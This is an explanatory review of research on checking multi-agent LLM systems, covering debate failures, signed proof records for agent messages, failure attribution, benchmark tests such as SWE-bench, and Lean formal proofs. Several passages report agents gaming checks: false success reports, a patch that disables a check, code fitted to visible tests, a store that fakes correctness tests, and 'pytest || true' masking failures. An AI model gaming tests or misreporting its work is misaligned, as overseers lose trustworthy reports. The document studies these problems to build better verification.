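*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. The agents were open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B, and the tasks ranged from medical questions to programming. Language models sorted the failures into a taxonomy, and their labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 200 debates. Agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of the debates and reached a faulty consensus, for example by agreeing too early, in 83.4%.

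A debate that ends in a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition, so the 94.9% is not very surprising. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents had agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and only 20% of the successful ones. The model that labelled the errors in the successful debates didn't know how they had ended, so knowing the outcome could not have biased those labels.

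Pitre and colleagues also tracked whether the agents' initial majority answer survived discussion. That answer was wrong in about 61% of debates, and discussion corrected about a third of these. When it was right, discussion overturned it in 9% of cases. Discussion therefore helped on average, but much of the improvement came from a single set of medical questions. Agents that started out right but in the minority were overruled in 13.5% of all debates and persuaded the group in 5.8%. On ethics questions, the figures were 28.8% and 1.9%.

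Many of these failures began in the second round, when the agents first read each other's answers. Increasing a team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents retrieve documents helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agents also grew more confident when they were wrong, which is a problem for debate methods that weight answers by stated confidence.

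### Escaping a wrong consensus

Looking up the right answer may not be enough if the other agents then overwrite it. Gupta (2026) studied this in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, using a shared record of 16 entries that should all hold the same value. At the start, 14 are wrong. In an ordinary update, an agent reads three random entries and overwrites a random entry with the value it considers most plausible. In a check, a program looks up the true value and writes it into one random entry.

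If *x* is the share of wrong entries, an agent that follows the majority of the three writes a wrong value with probability

3*x*² − 2*x*³.

This figure is 96% when 14 of 16 entries are wrong and 16% when a quarter are wrong. Ordinary updates tend to make the record worse if more than half of its entries are wrong, and to repair it if fewer than half are. The checks therefore have to bring the share of wrong entries below one half before the agents continue.

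Nine checks reduce the expected number of wrong entries from 14 to 7.8. But the record then recovers in only 52% of cases, because some checks fall on entries that are already right and the updates that follow are partly random. It takes 23 checks for the record to recover in 95% of cases.

The timing of checks matters because agents can undo a correction before the next one arrives. In Gupta's model, 12 checks among 128 updates leave 30% of entries wrong at the end if all checks come first, 69% if they are evenly spread, and 46% if they all come last. The result for late checks overstates their benefit because errors are measured immediately afterward, before agents can overwrite the corrections.

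Gupta then replaced the idealised agents with real language models. GPT-4.1 mini almost always followed the majority. When two of its three reports were wrong, it wrote the wrong value in 95 of 96 cases. With early, spread and late checks, 34%, 60% and 46% of its final entries were wrong, much as the idealised model predicts. GPT-4.1 nano followed the majority less closely and did best with late checks. With only 18 runs per schedule, none of the comparisons with spread checks was statistically significant, so the benefit of early checks remains theoretical. Gupta also points out that it would be simpler to look up the true value once and write it into all 16 entries.

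### Ten announced fixes

An agent's message that "the tests passed" is a claim, and an agent that receives only claims has nothing to check. A record written by the machine that ran the tests is evidence, because the sending agent can't change it by wording its message differently.

In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) re-checked fixes on AITRAP, a live platform with 19 agents where a coordinating account tells the other agents which defects it has fixed. Of 179 announcements, ten claimed a specific change to the code. Lei and Lei searched for each change and confirmed six in the file that the announcement named.

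For two of the other four claims, the code was in a different file. For the third, it was in a file of the right name but in a directory that the search didn't cover. For the fourth, the code was there after all, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own negative verdict. Relevant code therefore existed for all ten claims, although Lei and Lei didn't run any of it to see whether it worked. They also counted three claims as suspicious because nobody had modified the file since the announcement. This test seems backwards, since a file would also show no later changes if an agent had repaired it and then announced the repair.

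Ten claims are too few to estimate how often agents report false fixes, and a human author of the study operates the account that made them. Advani's count of false success reports in customer-service runs is much better evidence on that question. The ten cases do show that the result of a re-check depends on details such as the search directory, and that a claim can be true in substance and still send other agents to the wrong file.

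### Proof-Carrying Messages

Common protocols for messages between agents can establish who sent a message, but this doesn't help when the sender is the one who may be wrong. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, which attach outside records to an agent's claims. When agent A sends agent B a message, the protocol works as follows:

1. Each of A's tool calls first goes to a signer, a service that A can't control. The signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision.
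2. For calls that matter, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If A runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as A's own report.
3. The signer adds every record to a log that A can't write to. It computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each record and combines the hashes in pairs until a single one is left. Changing any record would change this final hash. In a log of a million records, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular record belongs to it.
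4. A writes its message and attaches the records that support each claim. The signer signs the whole message.
5. B checks the signature and the records, which takes about a millisecond, and classes each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on A's own report is never proven.

The main difficulty is matching records to claims. Suppose agent A asks agent B to refund $120 and claims that Alice approved it. Agents name their own calls, so A could ask Alice for permission to read a file, name that call "refund-81-approved" and present her approval as if it were for the refund. B therefore needs three linked records: the approval, the request that Alice answered and the decision that shows which call it concerned. B must also compare the approved call with the requested refund. Similarly, B rejects any claim based on the command *pytest || true*, because it reports success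 whether or not the tests pass.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained a lie. It rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. All ten cited a test run that had passed, but the code had since changed and the tests now failed. A2A, a widely used protocol without such records, accepted all 712 because it doesn't check the content of messages. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, so the error rate against an inventive attacker could be higher.

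A proven claim establishes only that an event happened. It doesn't establish that the result still holds, as the ten accepted lies show, or that the action was right. Alice may have approved a refund for a customer who never paid, and a test command can report success without running any tests. An agent misled by a malicious web page can still request anything its permissions allow. Agent A also chooses which records to attach, so agent B can't conclude from a missing record that something didn't happen. The proofs also depend on the signer being honest.

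The protocol covers only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a person approved a call, that the agent reached a certain server, and that it wrote a certain file. For the refund message discussed earlier, the protocol could prove that the agent contacted the payment provider, but not that the customer received the money.

### Finding the agent and the step that went wrong

After a failure, developers want to know which agent introduced the error and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark for this, Who&When, built from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, provided the later steps are adjusted to match. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were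 unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

Zhang and colleagues first tried GPT-4o on the logs. When it read a whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. It found the exact step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports much better results with Claude Opus 5. The GPT-4o figures in the table come from runs in which the model wasn't given the right answer to the task.

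| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5, step by step | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Opus 5, influence graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

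A program assembled each generated team for a single task, and these teams' logs have at most ten steps. Magentic-One's logs have up to 130 steps, and even the best method in the table misses the right step in seven out of ten of those cases. Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models, because Opus 5 does far better than GPT-4o with the same simple procedure.

Scoring a method on whether it names the right agent makes it look better than it is. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o blamed the right Magentic-One agent in 59.8% of cases but found the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. Counting near misses as correct can also mislead. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a step-by-step method found the exact step in 27.2% of cases and came within three steps in 60.9%, but in a ten-step log that window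 covers most of the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore compares each method with a guess based only on a step's position in the log.

BLADE, the method of Guo and colleagues, looks for where an error entered rather than where it was repeated. A model first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then examines the most likely handoffs and classifies whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In the birthplaces example, the error lies in the handoff from the program's output to the agent that misread it. Finally, the model uses these findings and the whole log to pick the decisive step. On 1,228 failed runs, this method found the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than reading the log alone. Providing only the dependencies between steps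 gave mixed results.

Diagnosis may be easier within one fixed system, because its failures tend to repeat. *EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures of the programming agent SWE-Agent into only three kinds: incorrect code, editing errors and looking in the wrong place. Its method compares new runs with past failures, and it reached F1 scores of 63% to 79% on three systems, where F1 penalises both missed and false diagnoses. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

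Verdicts that are unreliable for single runs can still be useful when added together. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues totaled the verdicts on Magentic-One, all three of their methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the source of the most failures. Developers can use these totals to decide which agent to improve first, but not to work out what to change.

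## Checking software by running it

A checker can run a program instead of relying on what agents report about it. An execution-based check runs the output or, like the programmed checks in OpenComputer, reads the state it left behind, then compares the result with what should have happened. That comparison needs an oracle, which is a way to determine the correct result, and the common kinds of software test differ mainly in where they get one.

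### Splitting a restaurant bill

Suppose an agent has to write a function that splits a bill, given in cents, among *n* people. The shares must be whole cents that add up to the bill, and no two may differ by more than one cent. The agent's function divides the bill by *n* and rounds down to get each person's share. For $9.00 and three people, it correctly returns 300 cents each. For $10.00, it returns 333 cents each, leaving one cent unpaid.

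A parser or compiler uses the rules of the programming language as its oracle. It would reject the function for a missing bracket, and a type checker might reject it for returning one number instead of a list. Losing a cent doesn't break any rule of the language, so the function passes both checks.

For an example test, the oracle is an expected answer that someone has written down. A test that splits $10.00 among three people, with expected shares of 334, 333 and 333 cents, finds the bug, but one that splits $9.00 misses it.

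A property-based test doesn't need expected answers. The tester states a condition that every result must meet, such as that the shares add up to the bill, and a program checks it on many generated inputs. The metamorphic relations for the exponential function were conditions of this kind, applied to several runs at once. With random bills and one to ten people, a test with ten inputs would miss the lost cent only about once in 200,000 attempts. If the agent repairs the function by adding all leftover cents to the first share, a bill of $10.01 split among three people gives 335, 333 and 333 cents. These shares add up, but the first person pays two cents more than the others. The second condition, about the difference between shares, is needed to find this error.

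Testers can also compare the function with a trusted implementation, such as an established accounting program. If that program returns 334, 333 and 333 for the $10.00 bill, the comparison reveals the lost cent. It also flags a correct function that gives the extra cent to the last person, so someone has to decide which differences matter. The comparison can't detect an error that both programs share.

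Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Its oracle is the assumption that programs shouldn't crash. A fuzzer will soon run the bill-splitting function with zero people, which makes it divide by zero and crash. It will never find the lost cent, because that error doesn't cause a crash.

| Check | Lost cent | All leftover cents on the first share | Zero people |
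|---|---|---|---|
| Parser or compiler | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Example test, $9.00 for three | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Example test, $10.00 for three | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Property-based test, shares add up | Found | Missed | Found if the inputs include zero |
| Trusted implementation | Found | Found | Depends on the other program |
| Fuzzing | Missed | Missed | Found |

The lost cent violates a written requirement, and a checker that accepts it has what Krentsel and colleagues call an evaluation gap. More tests or a proof can in principle close such a gap. But the requirements don't mention the case of zero people, so even after the fuzzer finds the crash, someone still has to decide whether the function should return an empty list, show an error message or do something else.

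### VeriMAP: a planner that writes the checks

A team of agents can run such checks while it works, provided somebody writes them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, gave this job to the agent that plans the work. Their system, VeriMAP, proceeds as follows:

1. The planner, GPT-4.1, splits the task into subtasks and records which subtask needs which earlier results. It fixes a name and format for every result and writes one or more checks for each subtask. A check is either a short Python program or an instruction in ordinary language.
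2. The executor, the cheaper GPT-4o mini, works on one subtask at a time. It receives the instructions and the earlier results it needs, but not the overall task.
3. The verifier runs the Python checks and asks a language model about the others. The result must pass all of them. If it fails one, the verifier returns the error message or the model's explanation.
4. The coordinator lets the executor try up to three times. If the subtask still fails, the coordinator sends the record of the failure to the planner, which writes a new plan, and the work starts again. The system gives up after five rounds.

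The planner never sees the benchmark's own tests, as Xu and colleagues state in the version published in 2026.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by VeriMAP and by three other systems: a single GPT-4.1 agent with the same tools, a team that planned but didn't verify, and a team whose verifier was a general LLM judge that could also use the tools.

| | Questions across several documents | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiad problems |
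|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4.1 agent | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Team without verifier | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Team with general verifier | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |
| VeriMAP without replanning | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |

VeriMAP's advantage over the general verifier was largest on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, and on the olympiad problems, where most of its checks were Python programs. On the questions that drew on several documents, nearly all checks were instructions to a language model, and the two systems did about equally well. This suggests that running code helped more than having a planner write the instructions for a language model.

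VeriMAP's lead over the single agent is less secure. It was only three of 74 tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard and 0.4 points on the olympiad problems, and without replanning VeriMAP did worse than the single agent on both. With o3 as the planner, VeriMAP beat a single o3 agent by 9.8 points on the olympiad problems but lost to it by 6.4 points on HumanEval. With Claude Sonnet 4, the single agent answered 84.4% of the multi-document questions and VeriMAP only 64.6%. GPT-4o mini still did most of the work in these VeriMAP teams, which may explain some of the losses.

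In one olympiad problem, the solver must decide whether there is a value of *x* that does not satisfy (1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0 for any value of *a*. Both the team with the general verifier and VeriMAP first proposed 2 and −2. For *x* = 2 the equation becomes 16 = 0, which is never true, but for *x* = −2 it becomes 0 = 0, so −2 is always a solution. The general verifier approved both values. VeriMAP's plan had passed the result of an earlier step to this one, and a Python check used that result to detect the error. The executor then corrected its answer.

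VeriMAP's checks still accepted nearly all of its wrong answers to olympiad problems. It failed on 58.8% of these problems, and Xu and colleagues report false acceptances on 55.4%. Retrying until the checks pass makes false acceptances more likely, as it does with LLM judges.

On BigCodeBench-Hard, the reported rates imply that the general verifier approved all 74 programs, including 53 wrong ones. VeriMAP's checks rejected 27 wrong programs and approved 17 wrong ones. They approved only 14 of the 30 correct programs, so more than half of the programs that passed were wrong. These results come from GPT-4.1, an old model, and current models probably write better tests.

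### What a repair loop improves

A check can also drive repairs, and what it measures then matters a good deal. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* with RADIANT, a system that turns written requirements for an autonomous underwater vehicle into formal descriptions of the vehicle. One of these is a small modelling language that defines the vehicle's kinds of parts and their properties. One agent drafts each description, another reviews it, and a program then checks it. If the description fails, a repair agent corrects it and the program checks it again.

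The researchers ran RADIANT ten times with each of three models and compared it with a single agent that got one call per description and no repairs. Each cell in the table gives the single agent's number first and RADIANT's second. The F1 scores measure how well the content matches a reference the researchers wrote by hand.

| | Qwen3-max | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling language has valid syntax | 0 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
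| Generated program builds a valid vehicle model | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 1.00 | 0 → 0 |
| Concepts (F1) | 0.84 → 0.80 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Classes in the modelling language (F1) | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| Behaviour (F1) | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.97 |

With Qwen3-max, the share of syntactically valid modelling languages rose from 0 to 0.80, but the content stayed about the same, and its only statistically significant change was a small drop in the behaviour score. A parser can report a missing declaration to a repair agent, but it can't detect that the language lacks a class for obstacles. The rise from 0 also overstates the improvement, because the single agent left out the same mandatory declaration at the top of the file in all ten runs.

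DeepSeek-V4's content did improve in part. Its behaviour score rose because a further check looked for requirements that the description had left out. Sonnet's output was already valid in the modelling language every time, and the extra rounds made its content worse by adding superfluous classes. This is fairly good evidence that a loop improves what its check measures but doesn't reliably improve much else. The experiment doesn't isolate the loop's effect, though, because the team also had more calls to the model and a finer division of work.

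### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

With a very good set of tests, teams of agents have built large programs almost on their own. In the best-known case, described in Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), the researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler for the programming language C. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had no internet access and shared one codebase. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, worked on it, merged its changes and picked the next task. In two weeks they wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

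Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because agents working towards a faulty test "will solve the wrong problem". He collected established compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests when he saw new kinds of mistake. Late in the project, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he had every change tested automatically before it could enter the shared code.

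Compiling the Linux kernel is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a trusted implementation. The test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the program compiled some of those files with GCC instead and tried again. Halving the set of possible files each time would isolate one faulty file among 1,000 in about ten rounds. This let different agents look for bugs in different files. Some failures appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding these pairs took more work.

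The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including GCC's "torture" suite. It built a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, along with the database PostgreSQL, the video program FFmpeg and the game Doom.

The remaining defects were mostly things the tests didn't cover or the agents couldn't fix:

- For an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the compiler's code was over 60 KB, while the limit is 32 KB. The agents made the compiler call GCC for this stage.
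- Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, still had bugs, so the demonstration used GCC's.
- It failed to build some projects.
- Even with all its optimisations switched on, it produced slower code than GCC with all of them off.

A test that checks only a program's output does not detect slow code. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM. Lattner considered the compiler a competent textbook implementation, at about the level of a strong team of undergraduates.

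A later project at the software company Cursor also used a program with an obvious trusted implementation. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes agents that built the database program SQLite from scratch, after an earlier attempt at a web browser. An improved way of coordinating the agents gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

Few tasks come with decades of tests and a working original. In SWE-CoWork, a simulated software company, agents had to gather requirements from 26 simulated colleagues, who sometimes contradicted each other. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change fixes the problem, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments.

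### Tests that accept wrong code

Most measurements of programming agents rely on ordinary projects' tests, which are weaker than a compiler's test suite. The best-studied example is SWE-bench, which uses problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the report and the code as it was before the repair, and submits a change to the code, called a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the developers wrote when they fixed the problem. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which software engineers screened for unfair tests.

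In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) noticed that SWE-bench ran only the test files that the developers had changed for their repair. When they ran all of a project's tests on the patches of three agent systems, 7.8% of the patches that had originally passed now failed. Running all the existing tests corrects this problem without new ones, but it takes more computing time.

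To find errors that even the full tests miss, Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests on which the agent's patch and the developers' patch behave differently. The model succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference doesn't prove an error, since two correct programs can split a bill differently, one giving the extra cent to the first person and the other to the last. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the systems' scores by roughly six percentage points.

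One of the wrong patches was for the mathematics library SymPy. In a certain mode, creating an ordinary point caused an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the point had none. The developers corrected the test for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch instead disabled the test in that mode, which removed the error but also let the library accept points with imaginary coordinates.

Later work found more errors by attacking the tests deliberately. With extra tests and a corrected program for reading the test results, *UTBoost* (2025) found 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, went further in two stages:

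1. They traced which lines of code affect the repair or depend on it, and had a language model write tests for the lines that no test had reached.
2. They had the model write plausible but wrong versions of the developers' patch. Whenever one of these passed, the model wrote a new test to reject it. It also wrote correct alternative versions and loosened any test that turned them down.

The procedure produced stronger tests for half of the 500 tasks. These tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems (2,184 of 11,041). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The method strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, so harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests.

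Some of the rejected patches may be right. In one task, the agent has to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test uses the password "secret". The new test uses a number, and 25 patches fail it because they don't convert the number to text. Whether those patches are wrong depends on whether anyone uses a numeric password, and the task description, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. The 19.8% figure is therefore probably closer to an upper estimate of what these tests can show than to an exact error rate. Tests also leave out much of what project maintainers consider before they accept a patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined this gap.

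### Tests that reject right code

Tests can also reject correct patches. By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, both for this reason and because models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, so higher scores increasingly reflected this exposure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible.

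The most common flaw (35.5%) was tests that only one particular implementation could pass. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called *get_annotation*, which the task description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description didn't specify. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.

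The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI had chosen because a model kept failing them. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of the 82 could be solved from the description alone, an agent that solved every other task would score 83.6%, and the best systems had already reached 80.9%.

Exposure to the tasks in training also makes unfair tests more misleading. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory because the code is public. A model that has memorized the name of a required function passes an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter memorized from the project's release notes.

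OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Engineers judged 249 of these broken, while a review by agents, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, so agents seem to find weak tests harder to recognise than unfair ones.

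Some tests are wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from the software tool Flipt, which has an operator meaning "is not one of". The number 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the operator should return true. But the test requires false, which means an agent that follows the instructions fails. Flipt's developers had made this mistake and later corrected it, but the benchmark copied the uncorrected version.

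Datacurve, which sells a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, measured both kinds of error on 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of right ones, while DeepSWE's accepted 0.3% and rejected 1.1%. At SWE-Bench Pro's rates, an agent that is right half the time would score only 42%, and one in ten of its accepted patches would still be wrong. Datacurve had an interest in the result, and an LLM judge decided which patches were right, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, the difference has a plausible explanation. According to Epoch AI, people wrote DeepSWE's checks specifically to test observable behaviour, whereas SWE-bench's tests come from developers checking their own fixes.

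### When one agent writes the code and the tests

Agents that write software usually write tests for it as well, and a test can repeat the agent's own mistake. If an agent writing a function to split a $10.00 bill among three people thinks each should pay 333 cents, which leaves one cent unpaid, it may make that the test's expected answer. The test will then pass the agent's faulty function and fail a correct one, however many times it is run.

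A separate tester helps if it works from the requirements and doesn't see the code first. VeriMAP partly does this, since its planner writes the checks before the executor starts. But the planner also writes the executor's instructions, so if it misreads the task, the instructions and the checks contain the same mistake.

Agents that can see the tests may fit their code to them. The AgentSWE study gave AI systems 25 tasks that required them to build agents. Systems that scored above 90 on the visible examples averaged 9.9 on unseen tests, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals*, though part of the drop came from failures to run at all. Hiding the tests doesn't solve the problem if agents can guess them. One key-value store passed every correctness test by regenerating predictable values instead of storing them.

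Developers can check their tests by planting errors in the code, much as Yu and colleagues did with their wrong patches. For example, a developer could make the bill function round up instead of down, so that three people splitting a $10.00 bill pay 334 cents each, two cents too much in total. The example test with $9.00 still passes, which shows that it passes whether the function rounds up or down. The developer can discover this without knowing which version is right.

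## Formal proof

A formal proof of the bill-splitting function covers every bill and every number of people, while a test covers only the bills that someone tried. The proof is possible only if someone has first written down exactly what the function should do.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in an exact formal language. Lean is the one behind the AI results below. A very small theorem shows the division of labour:

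1. Someone writes the statement: if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for whole numbers *m* and *n*, then there is a whole number *k* with *a* + *b* = 2*k*.
2. Agents look for a proof by any means they like. They can guess, argue with each other or try a thousand versions. One of them proposes *k* = *m* + *n* and cites the distributive law, which turns 2*m* + 2*n* into 2(*m* + *n*).
3. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by a permitted rule. It accepts *k* = *m* + *n*. It would reject the same argument with *k* = *m* · *n*.

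The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever found it, so if a team of agents fails 999 times and the kernel accepts its thousandth attempt, that proof is as trustworthy as an expert's. Retrying until an LLM judge accepts an output lets errors through, but retrying with a kernel that never accepts a wrong proof only takes more time. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the agents have to supply the proof and the kernel only checks it.

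People still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement being proved. The kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, and a second, independently written kernel can recheck the proof. Lean lets an author skip a step with the keyword *sorry* or add new axioms, so an auditor looks for both.

### Unique games and exotic spheres

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, unless P = NP, no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation technique on many optimisation problems. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard technique guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and improving on that guarantee is now known to be as hard as solving the problem exactly.

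The proof has a Lean certificate, so mathematicians can know that the theorem is true without understanding the argument, though they still want to understand it. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that apparently almost none of the 372 proofs had yet been understood by a human. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, compared the text of this proof to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Many of the other results have no Lean certificate. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) marks those that do and repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

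In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. One exception, an "exotic" sphere, is enough to refute it. OpenAI published six papers, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) sets out how much of them the formal proof covers:

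| Claim | Proved in Lean |
|---|---|
| At least one exotic sphere exists, by an argument that counts "monopoles" | Yes |
| The lead paper's argument for exotic spheres, which uses Khovanov homology | No |
| Infinitely many exotic spheres exist | No |
| The exact value of a geometric quantity, the Yamabe invariant | No |

A mistake in the lead paper would therefore not rescue the conjecture, but it could still undermine the paper's other results. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, joked that the Khovanov argument, which builds on Morrison's own earlier work, might be "nonsense" without a Lean proof. Morrison then opened a project to formalise the argument, with a plan that divides it into small items, and invited readers to set their AIs to work on them. The project can accept proofs from strangers' agents because the kernel checks each one. The kernel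 does not check the plan itself, and Morrison asked mathematicians to help correct it.

### What people still have to read

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) scanned 327,902 lines of Lean from OpenAI's release. It found no skipped steps or added axioms outside a template file that poses the problem. The configuration permits only Lean's three standard axioms. The theorem statement takes a few lines and is adapted from a formulation of the conjecture already in Lean's mathematical library, which is reassuring because the wording wasn't invented to suit this proof.

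The auditors also plan to review the definitions used inside the proof. These definitions help a reader follow the argument, but a bad one can't make the theorem false, because the kernel has checked that the theorem follows. The theorem's meaning depends only on the definitions its statement uses, directly or through other definitions.

A single word missing from the statement can matter. The statement covers only Hausdorff spaces, in which any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Without that condition, one could glue a second copy of a small patch onto an ordinary sphere along half of the patch. The resulting space has the sphere's overall shape in the sense the statement uses (homotopy equivalence), but it isn't a sphere. The kernel would accept it as a counterexample, even though it reveals nothing about exotic spheres.

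Checking statements is still far less work than checking proofs. OpenAI's August release contained ten results with Lean certificates, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader has to compare twelve formal statements with their intended meaning instead of reading 249 pages. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that a mathematician must also judge whether a result matters. A kernel also cannot determine whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions in existing papers, which formal proofs would not have revealed.

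### A sorting program that returns nothing

For a program, someone usually has to write the statement from scratch. Suppose agents must write a function that sorts a list of numbers and prove it correct. An obvious first attempt at the statement is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is valid and takes one line, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers in the wrong order.

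The statement also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input, meaning that each number appears equally often in both lists. "The same items" could also mean only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, but then a function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still satisfy the statement.

| Statement | Empty list | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
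| … and contains the same numbers | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| … each equally often | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

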